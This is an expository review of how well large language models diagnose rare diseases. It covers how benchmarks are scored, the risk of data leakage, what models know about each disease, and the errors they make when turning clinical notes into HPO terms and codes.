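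| RareArena's three-level scale | 1 out of 2 |
| The RaDaR team's rule for hospital records | Wrong |

Reese and colleagues accepted a broader Mondo entry only if it was close to the recorded disease in the hierarchy, so a very general answer, such as "genetic disease", would get no credit. Their program could not find a Mondo entry for about 5% of the names.

GPT-4o grades the answers in RareArena, the large set of published case reports. It gives 2 points for the same disease or a synonym, 1 for a broader category and 0 for anything else, and the researchers have to decide whether a 1 counts as correct. Its scores for first answers closely matched those of two doctors, with kappa values of 0.95 and 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For lists of five answers, the values were 0.83 and 0.87, slightly below the 0.89 between the doctors.

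The RaDaR team tightened this rule by accepting a broader category only if it contained fewer than ten diseases. "Metabolic disease with cataract", for example, is too vague to count as a diagnosis of one enzyme deficiency. The team also gave 0 to any answer more specific than the recorded diagnosis. But when it scored doctors' answers in a separate trial, its reviewers gave the highest mark to answers that were more specific and accurate than the recorded diagnosis.

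Other teams have been stricter about broader answers. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), which describes the model RareSeek-R1, Yang, Huang and colleagues let each model name up to 20 diseases, converted the names to Orphanet codes and counted broader matches only in secondary analyses.

Reese and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies of language models and diagnosis. In 34 of them, people, usually doctors, decided whether each answer was right. Half of the studies had 78 cases or fewer. In one study, two scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores for 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal's diagnoses are often long, which makes partial answers hard to judge. For a patient with a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of the blood and of an artificial blood vessel, GPT-4 suggested an infected heart valve, a similar diagnosis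 that doesn't name the bacterium.

### Cases the model may have seen

Data leakage means that a model's training data included the test cases or the articles they come from. Nguyen and colleagues rated the risk of leakage as high for 18 of the 19 results. The rating doesn't show how much leakage raised any score. Outsiders usually can't check for leakage, because most test cases come from published reports and few developers disclose their training text.

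The one result with a low rating is from MAC, a system of several models working together. Its developers tested it on the MAC Medline cases, which are case reports from after 2022. Single models scored much lower on these cases than on RareBench. Either leakage or the lack of repeated diseases could explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Some evidence counts against the simplest kind of leakage, in which a model remembers the wording of a report. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o the same 4,917 phenopackets in ten languages. It ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine. Most medical literature is in English, so a model that depended on remembered sentences should have done clearly worse in Turkish or Czech.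 The test can't rule out subtler leakage, because a model may learn from a report that a combination of findings led to a particular diagnosis and then use this in any language. Chimirri and colleagues think GPT-4o had probably seen some of the published data.

Leakage is a more obvious concern when developers train a model further on rare-disease cases, because the model's scores can fall sharply on diseases those cases did not include.

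### Case reports and hospital records

Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis and tend to include the findings that support it. Cross and Sun (2026), whose MIMIC-RD benchmark uses hospital records, criticise earlier tests for relying on such idealised cases or for taking the diagnosis from ICD codes, which miss many rare diseases.

Models score very high on the most idealised cases. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 63 genetic conditions, each described by two to five characteristic findings, in which the models' first ten answers included the right disease 81% to 89% of the time. In another study they cite, GPT-4 had to name the causal gene for 276 published cases, and its first ten answers included the right gene in less than 14% of them. Naming a gene is harder than naming a disease, because one gene can cause several diseases and one disease can have many causes.

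Models don't always score lower on hospital records than on published cases. RaDaR did better on records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital than on Reese and colleagues' phenopackets. Patients often reach a large referral hospital after doctors elsewhere have examined them, so their records can contain a lot of evidence.

Reported accuracy also depends on where researchers cut off the patient record. On RareArena, RaDaR scored 42.53% on early-stage descriptions and 70.34% when the text continued until just before the final diagnosis. Test results also improved the accuracy of both GPT-5 and RareLens's own diagnostic model. Chen and colleagues report that the RareLens model's first five answers included the right disease for 79.6% of patients at the first visit and 96.1% once the results were available.

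### RaDaR and Exomiser on the same cases

RaDaR reportedly outperformed Exomiser on Reese and colleagues' phenopackets, but that result is hard to reconcile with Exomiser's earlier scores on the same cases. The two teams' published methods explain only part of the discrepancy.

The two teams used different metrics. RaDaR's 48.17% is its Recall@5, while the best-known figure for Exomiser, 35.5%, is its Recall@1, so the 13-point gap between them is not a meaningful comparison. Reese and colleagues did not report Exomiser's Recall@5, but it can be estimated. Exomiser's score rose by 12.2 points from Recall@3 to Recall@10. Later answers usually add less than earlier ones, so the fourth and fifth should have added at least two sevenths of this rise, or 3.5 points. Exomiser's Recall@5 would then be about 50% or higher, slightly above RaDaR's.

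The metric therefore explains why RaDaR's lead over Exomiser looks so large, but not why RaDaR led at all. Exomiser must have scored lower in the RaDaR team's run than in Reese and colleagues' run. One possible reason is the software version. Reese and colleagues used Exomiser 14.0.1 with its June 2024 data, whereas the RaDaR team say only that they ran it on phenotypes alone, not which version they used.

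Scoring could matter more. The RaDaR team describe their scoring rules for RareArena and hospital records, but not for these phenopackets. Exomiser usually names gene-specific forms of a disease, so its top five answers for Mira might all be types of Bardet-Biedl syndrome other than hers. Reese and colleagues intended their scoring to treat all genetic forms of the syndrome as equivalent. Under a stricter rule, all five answers would be wrong, while a language model that answered only "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" might get credit for a broader match.

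A smaller uncertainty is that the RaDaR team report 5,213 cases in their text but 5,627 in their overview of the benchmarks. They also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out benchmark contamination.

On this evidence, RaDaR is probably about as accurate as Exomiser when each gives five answers, and its reported lead is not established. It would still be a clear improvement on o1-preview, whose Recall@5 on these cases must lie between 31.2% and 36.8%. Phenotype-driven tools may still be better at ranking the right disease first. In the RaDaR study, LIRICAL had the highest Recall@1 on RareBench of all the systems tested, including the language models, although gpt-oss had a higher Recall@5.

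### A Recall@10 of 37% or 10%

In Reese and colleagues' test, o1-preview included the right disease in its first ten answers for 36.8% of patients. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on patients from the same collection and found that this share, called Recall@10, rarely exceeded 10%. Peter Robinson and Melissa Haendel co-wrote both papers, so the difference is not a dispute between rival groups.

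Some of the difference comes from the models. Groza and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but not o1-preview. Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o with much the same software and scoring as Reese and colleagues, and GPT-4o's Recall@10 in English was 31.2%. Going from o1-preview to GPT-4o therefore accounts for about 6 of the 27 points.

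Differences between the patients can't explain all of the remaining gap. Chimirri and colleagues used 4,917 patients, of whom GPT-4o got 1,532 right. Groza and colleagues used a later release of the same collection, with 8,174 patients. If that release still includes the earlier patients, and GPT-4o failed on all the added ones, its Recall@10 would still be about 19%.

The remaining differences are in the prompts and the scoring. Chimirri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the patient's age and sex where known, when the disease began, and which findings were absent, and told it that the disease was genetic. Groza and colleagues describe giving the models only a profile of phenotypes. They matched the models' answers to Orphanet by hand and scored them in two ways. Under the exact rule, a model that answers "developmental and epileptic encephalopathy" gets no credit if the patient's record specifies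 type 4. The broader rule accepts that answer, and it consistently raised recall. It is closer to the rule Reese and colleagues used.

The 10% figure also summarizes six models, and GPT-4o may be one of the exceptions. The published figures don't show how many percentage points of the difference each of these factors explains.

The 31.2% is a better guide to what GPT-4o can do. Chimirri and colleagues published their prompts and scored every answer with the same program, whereas Groza and colleagues included direct diagnosis only for comparison with their main experiment, which tested what models know about each disease. Rescoring Groza and colleagues' answers with the Mondo program would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the scoring.

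### What a fair test would need

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers report results by prevalence, test models on diseases absent from their training, and check for leakage. They also call for prospective studies, which follow patients from a first visit before anyone knows the diagnosis, and which none of the 15 studies were.

In such a study, several hospitals would enrol every patient with an unexplained illness over some period and save the notes from the first visit. The researchers would run each program on those notes. Someone would have to code the findings for Exomiser, and the study would report how long this took. Doctors would then investigate as usual. The diagnoses could not have been in any model's training data, because they would not exist yet. Patients who turned out to have a common illness would stay in the study, since a program that suggests rare diseases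 for everyone would otherwise appear accurate.

The researchers would publish the exact version of every program, the prompts, the scoring rule and, where privacy allows, the answers. They would report Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 with both exact and broader matching. They would average the results separately over patients and over diseases, so that one common diagnosis could not dominate.

The main obstacle is time. The RaDaR team expect that a randomised trial within routine care could take years, and the models in it would be out of date by the end. Researchers could save the notes and run newer models on them later, as long as the notes and diagnoses stayed private. Testing models on case reports published after their training ended would be quicker, but each generation of models would need a new set, and doctors would still have chosen the cases and written them up with the diagnosis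 in mind.

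## Missing knowledge: what models know about each disease

A model that has learned nothing about a disease can't diagnose it, so missing knowledge is the simplest explanation for a missed diagnosis. Researchers can test for it by giving a model the name of a disease and asking for its features and its gene. Groza and colleagues did this for the whole Orphanet catalogue. The models gave patchy lists of features and did better on genes. The feature lists were about as good for very rare diseases as for less rare ones, although diagnostic accuracy falls steeply on the rarest diseases.

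### How a model learns a fact

Developers train a language model by having it predict each next word of a text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. When the text is a review of Bardet-Biedl syndrome, some of these adjustments strengthen the link between the syndrome's name and the words "extra fingers". One document changes the weights very little, and later documents on other subjects move the same weights in other directions, so a model usually retains a fact only if it comes up many times in training.

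*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports an experiment on BERT, a Google language model, that controlled how often each fact appeared in its training text. BERT recalled about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. But when the members of a group shared an attribute, BERT learned it perfectly even if each fact appeared only once, and it got about 80% of the exceptions right. Many rare diseases belong to families with shared features, so a model can guess some features of a disease that rarely appears in its training text.

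How well a model learns a fact depends on how varied the text about it is, as well as how often the fact is repeated. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models trained on one repeated sentence with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The models trained on the repeated sentence did clearly worse on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another, although their answers were often roughly right. A disease with a single case report gives a model few restatements to learn from.

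Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question changes with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They studied BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two model families whose developers had published the training text. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because only 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything relevant to the question.

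Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests the correlation doesn't arise simply because obscure questions are harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that the model's knowledge came from those documents. Both versions did badly on questions with few documents, so there was little knowledge to remove.

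*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds the same link between frequency and recall across several languages. The link appears early in training and grows stronger as training continues.

Models are also less accurate on medical facts that few papers mention. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took facts from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms and the relations between them, and counted the PubMed documents that mention both terms in each fact. Four in five of their 28,375 test facts had fewer than ten such documents. On these, the accuracy of BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, was about 23% lower in relative terms than on facts with at least 1,000 documents. For Llama 2, a general model, the drop was about 17%.

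### Why bigger models know more rare facts

Larger models recall more rare facts, but the gain from each increase in size is modest. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This is a demanding target because the people could read the source text. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10<sup>15</sup>. The higher estimate is about 600,000 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

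A more recent study combined the two influences in one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were correct. They fitted the results for 16 of the models with

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 papers to 100 helps as much, before σ is applied, as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation between results. The researchers' interpretation is that facts share the same weights and interfere with each other, so a fact comes through only if its own signal is strong enough. More text strengthens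 the signal, and a larger model has less interference. The data fit this account without proving it.

Better training methods do not seem to help models recall obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open models, parameter count closely predicted accuracy. Among 100 models, newer ones were no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that models can compress skills such as reasoning but must store arbitrary facts outright.

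Jiang's diagnosis figures fit this pattern, because the large DeepSeek models did much better than the small models on the rarer diseases. The models differ in their training text, so size may not be the only reason. Li's result also does not rule out that a developer could devote more of a model's capacity to medicine by training it on more text about rare diseases.

A model can recognise a rare disease's name but invent its features, which makes partial knowledge easy to mistake for full knowledge. Li and a few colleagues saw this kind of failure with a question they used to ask each new model, about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

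### Asking six models about every disease

Early tests of rare-disease knowledge used examination questions. *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDis-QA, a set of 1,360 multiple-choice questions about 205 diseases. Five small open models of the time scored between 36.4% and 71.6%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. Because the right answer appears among the options, even a high score doesn't prove that a model could list a disease's features unaided.

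In a study that appeared in December 2025, Groza and colleagues tested models without giving them answer options. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), Gemma 2 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They gave each model the name and synonyms of one disease at a time and asked for its core features and causal genes. The test covered 10,892 Orphanet entries, which probably include groups and subtypes as well as diseases.

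The models answered in ordinary words, which the researchers had to convert to HPO terms. A program called FastHPOCR proposed a term for each phrase, and the researchers kept it only if the three smallest models all agreed that it fitted. When a phrase had no match, these models suggested synonyms and the program tried again. The researchers checked the matches for 500 diseases by hand and found that 2.5% were wrong. Conversion errors therefore explain little of the results below, even though the three models that judged the matches were also among those tested.

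The researchers then compared each list with the features curators had recorded for the disease, using one set of profiles from Orphanet and another that the HPO team keeps for OMIM entries. Orphanet had profiles for only 4,281 of the 10,892 entries, with a median of 15 features each. The HPO team's set covered 8,363 OMIM entries.

### Exact matches and near misses

The Jaccard index measures exact overlap by dividing the number of terms on both lists by the number of distinct terms on either. If curators list 15 features for a disease and a model lists 12, of which 2 match, the two lists contain 15 + 12 − 2 = 25 distinct terms, so the index is 2/25 = 0.08.

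The models' scores were close to the one in this example. The median index was below 0.10 for all six, and below 0.05 for three of the smaller open ones. Limiting Orphanet's profiles to the features that patients often have barely raised the scores, to 0.11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4o, so obscure features were not the main problem. The models had still learned something, because twelve terms drawn at random from the 17,500 in the HPO would share on average only about 0.01 terms with a list of 15, compared with 2 in the example.

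The index gives no credit for a near miss, such as "extra finger" where the curators recorded a specific kind of extra finger. Groza and colleagues therefore also measured semantic similarity, which uses the links between HPO terms and how informative each term is. A term's information content is −ln(TF/N), where TF is the number of diseases with that term and N is the total number of diseases. The counts in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

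| Term | Diseases with the term, of 8,000 | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| Global developmental delay | 2,000 | −ln(0.25) = 1.39 |
| Polydactyly (extra fingers or toes) | 400 | −ln(0.05) = 3.00 |
| Mesoaxial polydactyly (an extra digit in the middle of the hand or foot) | 8 | −ln(0.001) = 6.91 |

Developmental delay occurs in so many diseases that it does little to narrow the search, while mesoaxial polydactyly leaves only eight candidates. The program scores a pair of terms by the most informative term above both in the hierarchy, or by the term itself if they are identical. If the curators recorded mesoaxial polydactyly and the model's output is "polydactyly", the shared term is polydactyly and the pair scores 3.00, compared with 6.91 for an exact match. If the output is "global developmental delay", the only shared term is the general one at the top, which applies to every disease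 and scores −ln(1) = 0.

The program finds the best match on the other list for every term, averages the match scores in both directions, and scales the result. Groza and colleagues say they divided by the sum of each list's similarity to itself, but this would cap the score at 0.5, and they report higher scores. They presumably divided by the average instead, which would give identical lists a score of 1.

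The median semantic similarity was about 0.55 for the two commercial models and about 0.40 for the open ones. These scores are much higher than the Jaccard scores, partly because the measure rewards vague answers. The smaller models tended to give short lists of very general terms, such as "intellectual disability", which lowered their exact overlap but raised their semantic similarity. A typical list was broadly correct but lacked detail, and for every model, raising the required similarity from 0.40 to 0.60 cut the number of qualifying diseases by more than half.

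### Why genes are easier than phenotypes

The models named causal genes much more reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a median recall of 0.64 against the genes in OMIM and Orphanet combined, and GPT-4o had 0.61. The open models ranged from 0.35 to 0.50, and the larger ones generally did better. All six also named genes that neither catalogue listed, and their precision (the share of the genes they named that were found in either catalogue) was lower than their recall.

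Groza and colleagues suggest that naming conventions are one reason. The gene behind Mira's disease is almost always written "CEP290", but doctors and patients describe her night blindness in many ways. Text about the gene therefore strengthens the link between the disease and one name, while text about the symptom is spread over many phrases. The researchers also point out that laboratory papers discuss genes at length, while descriptions of patients are scarcer and often behind paywalls.

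Accuracy also depends on how many correct answers a question has. Most genetic diseases have one causal gene but a dozen or more features. Yi and colleagues found that models did well on facts with a single correct answer, even when the literature rarely mentions them. BioGPT, a model trained on PubMed, was more than twice as accurate on single-answer facts as on facts with several correct answers. Of the facts with fewer than ten documents, 90.4% had several correct answers, which Yi and colleagues consider a main reason why models do badly on rare medical facts. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a model can give a true answer that differs from the expected one.

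A doctor who starts from symptoms gains little from a model's knowledge of genes. Knowing that variants in CEP290 can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome helps once Mira's sequencing results arrive. Before that, the model needs to connect obesity, night blindness and an extra finger to the syndrome, and the six models knew less about symptoms than about genes.

### When a model lists something the curators did not

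These scores count a term missing from the curated profile as an error, but the term may be true. To find out how often such terms are true, Groza and colleagues examined features that the two commercial models added to Orphanet's genetic diseases. They chose features in parts of the body for which Orphanet listed no features of that disease, expecting these to be the most likely to be made up. They found 1,300 and reviewed 130 by hand. Published reports supported 42.3% of the 130, OMIM already listed another 27.0%, and 30.7% were invalid.

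About two thirds of the additions that looked most suspicious were correct. For example, the models listed nephronophthisis, a kidney disease, as a feature of cranioectodermal dysplasia, which mainly affects the skeleton, teeth, hair and skin. Some of the invalid additions were understandable, because patients did have the problem, but as a consequence of another feature. The models also named genes that the literature supports but the catalogues lacked, including CEP290 for a form of Joubert syndrome, a brain malformation.

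An automatic search of PubMed abstracts was much less favourable, finding support for none of a model's additions for the typical disease. The search missed anything that appeared only in an article's full text, and it covered all six models, whereas the manual review covered only the best two. Neither result shows how many of a typical model's additions are true. But the Jaccard index clearly understates what the commercial models know, because it treats the curated list as complete.

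### Is rarity itself the cause?

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the scores and how common each disease is, either for exact overlap or for semantic similarity. The models described Leydig-cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of sexual development, about as well as the much better-known tuberous sclerosis complex. The researchers conclude that models do not simply reflect how often something appears on the web.

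Diagnostic accuracy, by contrast, fell with rarity both in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and across the benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

The two kinds of study weight their results differently, which explains part of the conflict. Groza and colleagues weighted each disease equally, while the usual accuracy figures weight each patient equally. Jiang and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they weighted diseases equally, but it did not disappear.

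Prevalence is also a poor guide to how much text a model has seen. A disease known in twenty families can have a large literature if biologists are interested in its gene. Groza and colleagues compared their scores with prevalence, not with the amount of text, so they can't rule out an effect of text. They also found that the models' lists matched the curators' better for diseases in both catalogues than for diseases only in Orphanet, which they attribute to gaps in the training data. The RareArena results also suggest that text matters, since accuracy followed PubMed mentions and not prevalence. Exposure during fine-tuning matters too. Nguyen and colleagues report that MINT, a model fine-tuned on rare-disease cases, ranked the right disease first for 47.6% of patients whose disease was in its training set and for 7.0% of the others.

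Jiang and colleagues compared rarer and less rare diseases that appear about equally often in text, and the gap in accuracy remained almost unchanged. This is some evidence that the amount of text does not explain the gap, but they had too few matched pairs to rule that explanation out. A larger comparison of this kind would be very useful.

The Jaccard index might also hide a real decline in knowledge as diseases get rarer. Suppose curators list 60 features for a well-studied disease, and a model lists 12, all correct, for an index of 12/60 = 0.20. For an obscure disease with 12 curated features, a model that lists 12 and gets only 4 right also scores 0.20, because the two lists contain 20 different terms. The scores are equal even though the model knows far more about the first disease. It's unclear how often this happens, since Groza and colleagues do not report how the length of the curated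 lists varies with prevalence.

This is probably because the two tests need different knowledge. Bardet-Biedl syndrome is one of the ciliopathies, diseases caused by faults in the tiny hairs on cells. Many ciliopathies affect the kidneys and eyes and cause extra fingers. Given the name of a little-known ciliopathy, a model can list these shared features and score reasonably well, much as BERT learned facts that fit a pattern after seeing them once. Many disease names also describe the disease, as "epidermolysis bullosa simplex with pyloric atresia" does. But to name the disease from a patient's findings, the model must know what distinguishes it from related diseases and choose an obscure name over better-known ones. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work showing that frequent facts can suppress related rare ones.

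When Groza and colleagues put the models' disease profiles into LIRICAL, the tool ranked diseases far better than the models did when asked for a diagnosis directly. The models therefore held some knowledge that they didn't use in diagnosis. A direct test would be to have one model both profile and diagnose the same diseases, then sort the answers by prevalence. Groza and colleagues had both kinds of answer for about 500 diseases, but they analysed only the profiles by prevalence.

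Jiang and colleagues' matching program had the same findings as the language models but lost far less accuracy on the rarer diseases. This suggests that the findings usually contain useful evidence and that the rarest diseases are not simply harder to recognise. However, the program's score fell sharply under the stricter rule for removing shared sources, which weakens this argument.

The evidence suggests that rarity limits what models know about a disease mainly because doctors write less about it, especially about the features that distinguish it from other diseases. The evidence doesn't show that models know nothing about the rarest diseases.

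### Knowledge that goes out of date

Some diseases are missing from a model's knowledge because doctors described them after its training text ended. Orphanet added 738 diseases between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 150 a year, which is a little over 2% of its catalogue. New diseases can therefore explain only a small part of a year-old model's failures on a broad benchmark, though the model has no information to help diagnose patients who have them.

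Groza and colleagues expect models to do worse on recently described diseases and suggest checking this by sorting test cases by date. They did not do this, and no published study seems to have done it for rare diseases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how models lose rarely written facts, also lists problems with knowledge that changes over time among the persistent and poorly understood failures.

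A later training date would only partly solve the problem, because little is usually written about a new disease at first. Orphanet can list a disease once the literature describes two patients, so a model trained the following year may see only a handful of documents about it. BLOOM did worst on general questions when its training data contained that few relevant documents.

Corrections to established knowledge may be harder for models to learn than new diseases. When researchers show that a gene does not cause a disease after all, the older articles stay in the training text and can greatly outnumber the correction. Models recall frequent statements best, so they would probably keep giving the old answer. Nobody appears to have measured this for rare diseases. Test scores can also suffer when the reference data are newer than the model. GPT-4o was available in May 2024, but Groza and colleagues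 compared it with Orphanet profiles from December 2024 and HPO profiles from March 2025, so anything curators learned in between would count against the model.

Developers can try to correct single facts by editing a model's weights. Yi and colleagues tested several editing methods on medical facts. ROME, which changes the weights in the part of the network that seems to hold a fact, worked best. For facts covered by fewer than ten documents, the edited model gave the new answer 98% of the time when the question used the wording of the edit, but only 68% of the time when the question was rephrased. The edits also changed about 16% of the answers to unrelated questions. Another method, MEMIT, changed only about 2% of those answers but gave the new answer to 47% of rephrased questions.

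Handling rephrased questions matters more in medicine than in most fields, because patients and doctors describe the same disease in different words. Even after editing, models also had more trouble with facts that have several correct answers, such as a disease's features, than with facts that have one. At about 15 features per disease, the 738 diseases that Orphanet added would need some 11,000 edits. Retrieval gives the model a current description along with the question, without changing its weights.

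## Weak concept understanding: from a patient's description to the right medical terms

A language model that has learned a lot about a disease can still miss it by failing to match the doctor's words to the right medical terms. For example, the specialist who sees Mira might write: "Bumps into furniture at dusk, extra finger by left little finger removed in infancy, denies hearing loss, uncle on dialysis." Exomiser and LIRICAL need this note converted to HPO codes. A language model can process it as written, but still has to resolve most of the same questions about what each phrase means.

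*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) splits the coding of a phrase into five steps, from spotting the phrase to attaching its code. The table regroups these steps and adds some decisions needed to code real clinical notes.

| Step | Correct result for Mira | Typical error | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the finding | "Bumps into furniture at dusk" is a symptom | The program skips it, because it contains no medical word | Ordinary obesity stays at the top of the list |
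| Tell present from absent | She has no hearing loss | The program records hearing loss | Alström syndrome overtakes Bardet-Biedl syndrome |
| Tell patient from relative | The uncle has kidney failure | The program records it for Mira | Unrelated kidney diseases move up |
| Choose the term | Postaxial hand polydactyly (an extra finger on the little-finger side) | "Abnormality of limbs" | Her most useful finding fits a huge number of diseases |
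| Give the code | HP:0001162 | A code that belongs to another finding | The software scores the wrong finding |
| Match the disease name | "BBS14" is Bardet-Biedl syndrome type 14 | The program finds no match | A correct answer counts as a miss |

### Finding the phrases

In RareBench, Chen and colleagues tested these skills in eleven language models, using 87 hospital records of patients with 34 rare diseases. The models had to list the phenotypes in each record as HPO terms, and their lists were compared with the phenotypes doctors had identified. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed terms that are right) with recall (the share of right terms that the model listed). If a model lists 20 terms and 5 of them are among the doctors' 10, its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 33%.

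GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, came first with an F1 of 24.5%. GPT-3.5 scored 17.2%, and two of the small models scored zero. When Chen and colleagues tested the two halves of the task separately, GPT-4 scored 64.9% at finding relevant phrases and 38.7% at turning phrases into HPO terms. Multiplying the two gives 25%, close to the score on the whole task, so most of the loss seems to come from the conversion. However, the scoring exaggerates the contrast, because a phrase counted if it meant the same as the doctors' phrase, while an HPO term had to match exactly. For example, "polydactyly" would score nothing where the doctors had chosen "postaxial hand polydactyly".

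GPT-4 also lost information before the conversion. It shortened "Shortness of breath after walking up three flights of stairs" to "shortness of breath", dropping the detail that shows how severe the symptom is. It overlooked a potassium level of 3.26 mmol/L, which is below normal. Low potassium is a main clue to several inherited kidney diseases, so overlooking it can lead to a missed diagnosis.

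Earlier work found similar limits. In *Identifying and Extracting Rare Diseases and Their Phenotypes with Large Language Models*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 could pick out rare diseases, other diseases, symptoms and signs in articles from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient organisation. Its F1 score was 47.2% with no example in the prompt and 61.0% with one well-chosen example. BioClinicalBERT, a much smaller model that the team had trained on annotated articles, reached 68.9%.

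Some of GPT-3.5's errors had little to do with medicine. It confused symptoms, which the patient feels, with signs, which a doctor can observe, a distinction that rarely matters for a diagnosis. It also marked "recurrent pregnancy loss" as a sign of antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disease that causes blood clots. The researchers counted this as wrong because the sentence used the phrase only to describe which women have the syndrome. But repeated miscarriage is one of the main features of the disease, so the model's answer was medically correct.

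Disease names are easier to pick out than findings. In *An Automatic and End-to-End System for Rare Disease Knowledge Graph Construction*, Cao, Sun and Cross (2024) gave GPT-4 extra information from rare-disease catalogues and tested it on a corrected version of the same articles. GPT-4's F1 was 83.5% for rare-disease names but 56.1% across all phrase types.

Hospital files are much messier than these articles. According to *Pheno+*, doctors seldom record HPO terms in routine care, and a patient's findings are scattered across free-text notes by many people. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 16,357 such notes on 143 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Specialists had chosen a median of 17 HPO terms per patient. In the team's program, RARE-PHENIX, a language model marks the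 findings and a later step converts them to HPO terms. With a version of Llama 2 that the team fine-tuned, the program recovered 71% of the specialists' terms, and 43% of the terms it listed were on the specialists' lists.

Clinicians then reviewed 271 terms that the program had missed. They attributed only 3% to extraction errors, where the notes clearly stated the finding, and the rest to the way doctors write. Some findings had never been written down, so no program could have extracted them. But the notes described most of the missed terms indirectly, such as "both feet appear to be small" for "Short foot". Matching these phrases requires concept understanding, so most of the 97% is better read as a weakness of the program than as a fault in the notes.

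### Findings the patient does not have

Doctors record what they have ruled out because absence is evidence too. In RareBench, GPT-4 correctly left out fever when a record said "no fever". But a program can still record a denied symptom as present when it later converts the phrases into HPO terms. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic program, tested on 750 cases, that made this mistake in 26 cases. Its notes had already labelled the symptoms as denied, but the program then looked for the HPO term closest in meaning. Denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis", and denied pain became "Pain insensitivity", a rare sign that points to a few inherited nerve diseases. "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance.

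Such programs search by similarity. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases about the same subject get similar numbers. "Hemoptysis" and "no hemoptysis" are about the same subject, so the search treats them as close matches.

There were only 26 such cases, but one inverted finding can reverse the order of two similar diseases. Suppose 90% of patients with Alström syndrome and 10% of those with Bardet-Biedl syndrome have hearing loss (both figures are invented). Mira's normal hearing then favours Bardet-Biedl syndrome by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. If the program records hearing loss instead, this favours Alström syndrome by 9 to 1, which changes the relative odds of the two diseases 81-fold.

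Denied symptoms are one of several things in a note that can be misread. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* lists others that need their own handling: uncertainty, timing, and diagnoses that a doctor is only considering. For example, "rule out Alström syndrome" means that the doctor is considering the disease, not that the patient has it.

### Why models invent codes

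A language model often identifies a finding correctly but gives it the wrong code. Hier and colleagues tested the coding step alone, with no clinical text to interpret. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B the exact name of each of 18,988 HPO terms and asked for its code. GPT-4o was right for 8.8% of the terms and Llama for 9.3%.

An HPO code such as HP:0001251, for ataxia (poor coordination), is an arbitrary number, so a model must have seen the name and the code together often enough to remember the pair. Hier and colleagues counted how often HPO terms and codes appear in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The average term gets 30,903 hits, and the average code gets 1.1. Because articles almost never include the codes, a model can learn a great deal about ataxia without learning its code.

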